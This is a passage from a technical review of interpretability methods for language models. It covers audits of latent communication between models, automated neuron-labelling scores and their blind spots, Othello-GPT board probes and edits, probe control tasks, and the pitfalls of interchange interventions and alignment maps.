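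Changes in the receiver's predictions did not correspond to changes in accuracy either. Some messages strongly affected the first token of the answer without improving the result, while some MATH-500 runs improved even though the first token's probabilities hardly changed.

### A larger audit, and facts only the sender knows

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a similar audit with 500 questions and five runs per condition. On GSM8K, their 4B receiver scored 92.36% alone, 89.24% with another question's cache and 90.76% with the right one. The total effect was −1.60 points, with −3.12 from adding the wrong cache and +1.52 from replacing it with the right one. Zhang and Emu's result shows the same pattern with larger effects. Their negative content gain at 8B did not recur here. The 8B receiver scored 93.68% with either cache, and the interval for the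 difference was −0.98 to +0.98.

On a set of medical exam questions, a message about the wrong question helped almost as much as a message about the right one. The 8B receiver scored 64.20% alone, 74.80% with another question's cache and 75.20% with the right one. Part of the improvement was in formatting. The scoring program could not read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers without a cache, compared with 34 with the right cache.

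The results also support the warning about zeros. Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, scored 79.20% on GSM8K with the right cache, 80.32% with another question's cache, and about 1% when Cheng and colleagues filled the cache with zeros. Comparing the right cache only with zeros would have made the messages seem essential.

In all of these tests, the receiver could often answer the question without the sender's message. Cheng and colleagues therefore made up facts that only the sender saw. Each fact paired a nonsense name with a nonsense "signal word", and the receiver had to choose which of four names went with a given word. When the sender's cache came from reading the relevant pairs, the 8B receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant pairs in the same format, accuracy was about 24%, close to guessing. The channel could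 carry specific content, and the receiver used it when it could not answer without it.

When the receiver was given another question's cache, its accuracy fell to about 11%, well below guessing. About 64% of its answers matched the correct answer to the other question, so it was using the wrong message. The other-example control is therefore not a neutral baseline when the receiver depends on the message, and comparing against it can overstate how much the right message adds.

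The same test gave different results for two other systems. One sends selected layers of the cache, and accuracy was about nine points higher with an example's own message than with another example's. The other uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for a different model, and Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts.

It is also unclear which part of a LatentMAS message a translator should describe, because the cache encodes both the sender's prompt and its latent thoughts. When Cheng and colleagues removed the prompt and kept only the newest thoughts, accuracy on the private facts fell to about 3.5%. This may mean that the receiver had been getting the facts from the cached prompt, but most of its answers had also become unreadable, so the test can't confirm it. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) studies which information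 from the sender's state should enter the message.

### A stricter substitution test

Both audits tested original messages, so applying their results to substitution tests, which use translations, is an inference. If a cache about the wrong question can raise accuracy, an English translation of the wrong message might too, perhaps by prompting the receiver to work step by step or format its answer properly. So researchers should compare the translation of the current message with both a translation of another example's message and no message at all.

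Suppose a receiver solves 50% of problems with no message, 62% with the translation of the right message and 60% with the translation of another problem's message (invented figures). The right translation raises the success rate by 12 points over no message, but only two of those points depend on its matching the problem. The other problem's translation serves the same purpose as the random phrases in the driving game, with the advantage that it comes from the same translator and has the same style as the right one.

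It makes sense to compare the right and wrong original vectors before testing translations. If the right vector gives no better accuracy than the wrong one, as with the 8B model on GSM8K, accuracy on that task cannot show whether a translation preserved the content. Tasks where only the sender has the necessary facts are more informative. For these tasks, a translated message about irrelevant facts in the same format would be a more neutral control than a translation of another example's message, which may mislead the receiver. In the nonsense-word test, the right cache's advantage was 89 points over another example's cache but 76 over a cache about irrelevant facts.

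Giving the receiver a translation of another example's message can provide useful evidence. If the receiver switches to that example's answer, as it usually did with the original caches, the English must have carried the specific fact that the answer depends on.

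## Labels for single neurons, tested by predicting when the neuron fires

Researchers have also tried to translate the output of a single neuron, which is much smaller than a message. Each layer of a language model contains a block, the MLP, that computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every token. A neuron computes one of these numbers, and it fires on a token when its number for that token is high. A label is a short phrase, such as "days of the week", that describes the text on which a neuron fires. Nobody has a list of correct labels, but anyone who can run the model can test a label by using it to predict which new passages will make the neuron fire, then checking whether they do.

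### Label, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this idea into an automatic test. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. For each neuron they took three steps:

1. They ran GPT-2 over 50,000 passages, picked out the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly, and had GPT-4 write a label from these.
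2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, read the label and some further text. Without seeing the neuron's real values, it estimated how strongly the neuron would fire on each token.
3. They scored the label by the correlation between the estimated and real values. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, even though the test passages included some on which the neuron fired strongly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower in larger models.

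A low score may mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor label, or that no short phrase fits the neuron. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that a short label would fit. The combinations they found had an average score of 0.718, which suggests that the neurons were much of the problem. But the researchers judged the combinations by the same score the search had optimised.

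They also considered whether a label might score well because it was a private code, with wording that only a model could use. Human raters preferred the higher-scoring labels, which is evidence against this.

### A six-token example

The research group EleutherAI illustrates labelling errors with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a neuron behaves this way and has two candidate labels, a broad one ("the word 'stop'") and a narrow one ("'stop' after 'don't'"). The figures in this example are invented.

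| Token | Real firing | Simulated, broad label | Simulated, narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "won't stop" | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "coffee" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tuesday" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the real firing, s for the simulated firing, and a bar for an average, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

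- Broad label: 80 / √(85.3 × 150) = 0.71
- Narrow label: 53.3 / √(85.3 × 83.3) = 0.63

Correlation ignores scale, so it makes no difference that the simulator guessed 10 where the real value was 8.

Precision and recall describe the two errors better. Precision is the share of label-fitting tokens on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label. The broad label has a precision of two thirds and a recall of 1, while the narrow one has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half.

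Replacing "bus stop" with an unrelated word such as "green" leaves the narrow label's score at 0.63 but raises the broad label's score to a perfect 1.00, even though the broad label is still wrong about every bus stop.

Real test samples usually look like this second version, because random text contains few near misses. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, work through the case of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five passages on which the neuron fired strongly and five random ones. If a share p of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is

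1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is 0.5%, so the test will almost always miss the false half of the label.

A label can also name something that accompanies the real cause. If a neuron fires on indented text, and nearly all the indented text in the sample is Python code, the label "Python code" will predict the firings in that sample very well but fail on an indented poem. OpenAI acknowledged that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat this criticism of predictive tests in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Testing a label on several different kinds of text would catch some of these errors.

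### Harder tests for the best labels

Huang and colleagues randomly drew 300 labels from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the passages fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

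Average precision was 0.64, meaning that a typical neuron failed to fire on about a third of the examples that fitted its label. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the examples that did make it fire fell outside the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. The labels' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons.

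Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so a label that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.80. The sample contained only high-scoring labels, so it doesn't show whether labels that score 0.9 are better than labels that score 0.3.

The test may have been too strict about weak firings. Huang and colleagues counted any value above zero as firing, but GPT-4 had written the labels from examples where the neurons fired most strongly. Vague wording also makes the labels hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Researchers have to decide what a label means before testing it, and a different reading would give a different error rate.

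Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the model's answers. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In each task, they replaced the values of a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept.

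On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons directly, by measuring how closely their firing followed the relevant words, and these had much larger effects than either other group. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for the task, but choosing by label had missed them. No single neuron changed an answer on its own in any task, but this is weaker evidence against a label because other neurons may carry the same information.

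### Cheaper scores and their shortcuts

Much of the later work labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Researchers test feature labels in much the same way as neuron labels.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two dominant scoring systems, OpenAI's simulation and a system from EleutherAI that costs about 150 times less. EleutherAI saves money by using cheaper models and a simpler task called detection, in which a model reads the label and decides which whole passages contain the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether the label describes them.

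Fuzzing has a serious flaw, because it is possible to score well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. A typical test had 20 examples on which the feature fired and five on which it did not. Each of the 20 was a window of 17 tokens centred on the strongest firing, which was therefore always on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets almost every item right without using the label, and it beat the language models that had produced the stored scores. Even answering "yes" every time would be right for 20 of the 25 items. On windows without the positional cue, shuffled labels scored near zero. Scoring a shuffled label alongside the real one is an easy control, like the random phrases in the driving game.

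The test can also run from label to text. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads the label and writes five texts that should make the feature fire and five that should not. The researchers run both sets through the original model and compare the feature's average firing. Both labels from the six-token example could pass this test. Given the narrow label, the language model would write five sentences with "don't stop", and the feature would fire on all of them. It might include "don't stop" in only one of the five "stop" sentences it writes for the broad label, but the average firing would still be higher than for the neutral texts.

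*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran two checks on 18 measures for scoring neuron labels. A sound measure should give a lower score when a label covers fewer correct examples, and also when it covers more wrong ones. Many common measures failed at least one of these checks, including the difference in average firing, recall alone, and any score computed on a mix of top-firing and random passages.

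A single label can also miss a second use of the same neuron. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in a small Gemma model that had an automated score of 0.93 but responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

All of these methods score a label and a neuron together, so a bad score could come from either. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), EleutherAI left out the label. In intruder detection, a person or a model sees several passages on which a feature fires and one on which it does not, and has to find the odd one out. In a faster version, a small model measures how similar the passages are. Across 56 features, human success at finding the intruder correlated at 0.50 with the detection score for written labels. Intruder detection shows whether the passages have something recognisable in common, but it can't validate a translation, because two readers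 might both spot the intruder and disagree about what the other passages share.

### What a neuron does to the output

A label may correctly describe all the inputs that make a neuron fire and still leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" fits either case.

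Bills and colleagues had a second score that took some account of effects. They replaced a neuron's real values with the simulated ones, ran the rest of the model, and measured how far its output probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

ablation score = 1 − E[ JSD(output with simulated values, real output) ] / E[ JSD(output with average value, real output) ]

A score of 1 means that the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This is a substitution test for one neuron, but it took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation. The score may also overstate how much the label explains, because the label determines only when and how strongly the neuron fires, while the neuron's own connections produce the effect. For example, the label "full stops" could score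 1 for a neuron that makes capital letters more likely, even though the label doesn't mention capital letters.

Other researchers write labels based on a feature's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions based on a feature's top-firing inputs with two kinds based on its influence on the model's output. It tests whether each description fits the inputs that make the feature fire and whether it fits the feature's effect on the output. Combining all three kinds of description gave the best results on both tests.

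*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a clear example from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Every time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the activation that the next layer receives. One neuron's vector makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects, and its automated label doesn't mention John.

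### The return to neurons in 2026

Many researchers had given up on labelling neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several results in 2026 have reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computations can be traced through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative firings separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

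The two percentages measure different things. The old figure came from automated scores on GPT-2, while the new one comes from preliminary audits of a modern model, whose result depends on what counts as one job and how many weak firings to include. Cammarata also describes how a tool can make a neuron look messier than it is. In many of the cases where a neuron for the Titanic appeared to be doing an unrelated job, it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it only examined the preceding text.

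Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, reached a similar view by studying outputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by both inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

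Goodfire also tested labels directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron was switched off, simulated values for its strong firings repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

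These results are much better than those of 2023, but a flawed description can still pass in the same ways as before. Random text contains few near misses, so 95% accuracy is weak evidence that a description's boundaries are correct. Writing text that makes a neuron fire would not expose a description that is too narrow. The repair test is the most demanding of the three because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model, but it covers only strong firings. Tigges and colleagues defend that restriction by showing that the model predicts nearly as well without most weak firings. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the studied neurons on each token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

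That figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed, allowing the same rise in error in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study did not test Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job. Even if every neuron had a correct label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each token, and the labels alone would not show how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

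## Reading the board inside an Othello-playing model: probes and interventions

Researchers build a probe by choosing a property, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, and training the probe to predict it from a network's activations. Neuron labeling works in the opposite direction, starting with a neuron and looking for words that fit it. In a board game, researchers can calculate the right answer for every position, so they can easily measure the probe's accuracy. Showing that the network represents the board itself is harder, and showing that it uses that representation to choose its moves is harder still.

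In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

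Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It learned to predict the next move from sequences of moves alone. Nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares are adjacent.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained on championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

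### Recovering the board and editing it

Each probe took the activation at one layer after a given move and classified the squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the activation's entries and picks the highest. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the entries in more complicated ways. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

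| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that labeled every square empty would be wrong 47% of the time. The untrained network is a useful control because its activations still carry some information about the moves, and a nonlinear probe might have computed the board from that information alone. The probe trained on those activations got a quarter of the squares wrong, so training the network must have made the board much easier to read.

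Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used the board. They took a partial game and chose a square, for example one with a white disc. They changed the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported a black disc there:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

Here x is the activation, p(x) is the probe's reading, B′ is the board the researchers wanted the probe to report, L measures how far the reading is from that board, and α sets the step size. Later layers also draw on earlier moves, which the edit does not change, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

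Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited model against the new board. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edited model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

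### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes did so badly that Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reused the same trained model, but their linear probe predicted "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the current player's point of view, instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Its best accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for a nonlinear probe, both for colours.

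The labels matter because a linear probe can't convert one vocabulary into the other. Let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour is

c = m × t

A disc's colour is the product of m and t, so no weighted sum of the two separates black from white. A disc that is "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next. The linear probe for colours could still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of all squares. If it got those right and guessed the colour of the rest, it would score about 76%, close to the accuracy the researchers measured.

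A researcher who used only linear probes and the obvious human labels, "black" and "white", might have concluded that the model had no representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Those labels and the alternative, "mine" and "yours", are both accurate, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. The original edits couldn't show which pair suited the network better, because on any single board, changing a disc from white to black also changes it from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse.

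The linear probe allowed a more specific test because it provides one fixed vector for "mine" on each square, which should work whichever colour is playing. Nanda and colleagues added these vectors to the model's activations and got 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, with 0.02 errors. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, drew only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. This also suggests that the model tracks players rather than colours.

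The board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had all the legal moves right at a layer before the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has a simpler method for positions with few empty squares. Yet editing the board in the second half of games still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without an edit. An intervention can therefore succeed even when the model has another way to reach the same answer.

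*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to several other language models, using new probing methods.

### When the probe does the work

Researchers train a probe on correct answers, so the probe may learn to compute those answers itself instead of reading them from the network. If an activation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to compute anything that follows from that input.

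Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a preposition. Since no rule of English predicts these tags, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined

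selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe had the highest accuracy, 97.3%, by only 0.1 percentage points, and it learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The problem was worse when the probes had to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. On that task, a probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on a random rule.

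Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher because it makes individual words easier to recognise, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

A low selectivity score doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, the probe should learn the random tags equally well from any activations, but some activations may make the task easier.

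A control task also has to preserve any shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

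### Copying an activation from a second run

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers still need interventions to test whether the model uses it. In the Othello experiments, the probe determined how to edit the activation. An interchange intervention instead replaces a value with one that the model produced for a different input, as in the test of neuron labels that copied values between prompts about years.

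Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, consider copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" to the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries something that affects the answer. It might stand for Paris, France or the Eiffel Tower, and this result alone is consistent with all three.

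A better test needs a case where different meanings predict different outputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use two sums. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to 11, so there is a one to carry. In 18 + 11 = 29, there is nothing to carry. Suppose someone proposes that part of an activation represents whether to carry. Researchers copy that part from the second sum into the first and look at the answer:

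| What the copied part represents | Predicted answer to 27 + 64 |
|---|---|
| Whether to carry | 81 |
| The last digit of the answer | 99 |
| The whole answer | 29 |
| Nothing the model uses | 91 |

They repeat this for many pairs of sums. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

Copying a whole activation would bring along everything else it represents, so researchers usually look for one direction in it. If v is a vector of length 1, copying along v gives

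h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

This replaces the activation's value along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains v so that copying along it produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The method is based on the theory of causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal values has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. The search may find a direction that passes the test through a mechanism the network never uses in normal operation.

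### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to work out by hand. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third number alone determines the output. The first has no effect, and the second would have one but is always 0. A base input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the source to the base changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected.

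We can also copy along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The values along v are 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source, so the formula adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly without changing the third number, which normally carries the signal. The first number supplies the information about the source, and the second, which is normally dormant, changes the output.

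They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model completes this one with "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. Copying the activation along one direction inside an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but copying the block's whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the activation passed between layers reduced the preference by 140.7%, so that the model tended to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of this direction that has no effect on later computation.

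In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree that such cases are illusions. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components may contribute to the same task, and changing one is then rarely enough to change the answer.

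Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the three-number network, they removed the part of the third number's direction that has no effect on the output, and calculated that copying along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. They got 1.8 because they left the remaining vector shorter than length 1. The copying formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 this way, so this network can't show whether the check is reliable.

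They argue more broadly that a real representation may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so overlap alone isn't a reason to reject it. They would treat a dormant pathway as an interesting fact about the network. That is reasonable, but someone translating an activation needs to know what it does in ordinary use. Copying the whole MLP block is the more informative control for this purpose, and the result suggests that the block doesn't normally pass on the order of the names.

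Interventions can also put a network into states that it never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They tested three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

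An edit that produces unnatural activations is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the difference, but it may also activate a pathway that normally does nothing. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the edited activations closer to natural ones, and the intervention on a seven-billion-parameter model remained just as accurate. The same concern applies to the Othello edits, especially those for boards that can't occur. The model's predictions matched the edited boards, but that doesn't show that its activations resembled any it would produce in a real game.

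### Matching any network to any algorithm

Some information may not lie along a single direction, so researchers sometimes use a more flexible alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They copy one or more of these coordinates from another run, then convert the result back into an activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, the test can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

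- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

A complex enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm, because each input has its own activation. The map can also convert the result into an activation that produces the required output, because every output has at least one activation that leads to it. The map then does the computing itself, much as an overly powerful probe would.

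The effect also appeared in experiments, even in networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on sentences like the Mary and John example, and a complicated nonlinear map reached close to 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Linear maps came close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

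One reply is that such a map is overfitted. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A learned map failed when the researchers tested it on sentences with names absent from its training data. Testing on new names or other unfamiliar input is therefore a useful control.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which the 2025 theorem doesn't cover. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation for a causal variable. But Sutter and colleagues argue that this restriction assumes in advance how networks represent information. The restriction can also mislead, since a linear test of the Othello model with the labels "black" and "white" would have missed its representation of the board.

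Linear maps can also mislead. In the 2026 work on addition, Sutter and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They learned a linear map only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation, and copying one of its coordinates changed the model's answers as the carrying hypothesis predicts. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy averaged 99.12% when they removed random pairs of dimensions instead. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model hardly relies on those dimensions to add.

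The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums that need a carry from those that don't, and another that raises or lowers the answer by ten. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. The model could therefore answer 81 in the worked example even if it never uses that combination to carry a one. The researchers also joined the carry direction to directions that changed the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as a method of addition.

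They made the problem clearer with a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they found a linear map that made Pythia-1B appear to follow it. They proved that such maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, the map can even be a rotation.

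Another check is to see where ordinary activations lie before any intervention. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already fell in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the absurd rule, the map separated masculine from feminine subjects, but both groups lay where the verb stayed the same. Only the intervention moved them into the singular or plural regions.

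*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match under intervention does not show where the network represents each variable. For Othello, removing the directions for "mine" and "yours" would test whether the model needs them to find legal moves. This test would work best in the first half of the game, because later the model may be able to find legal moves without the full board.

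## Models that answer questions about another model's activations

A verbalizer is a language model trained to take an activation as input and write text about it. Researchers can ask it about anything they can put into words, whereas with a probe they have to choose one property in advance. But a verbalizer, like a powerful probe, can compute answers itself, and it can also draw on world knowledge from its training.

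### Putting an activation into a second model

The early versions needed no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copied an activation from one run into another:

1. They ran a model on a source text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and saved the activation of the last token at one layer.
2. They wrote a second prompt that listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder, "x".
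3. They ran a model on this prompt, replaced the activation at the placeholder with the saved one, and let the model write the description.

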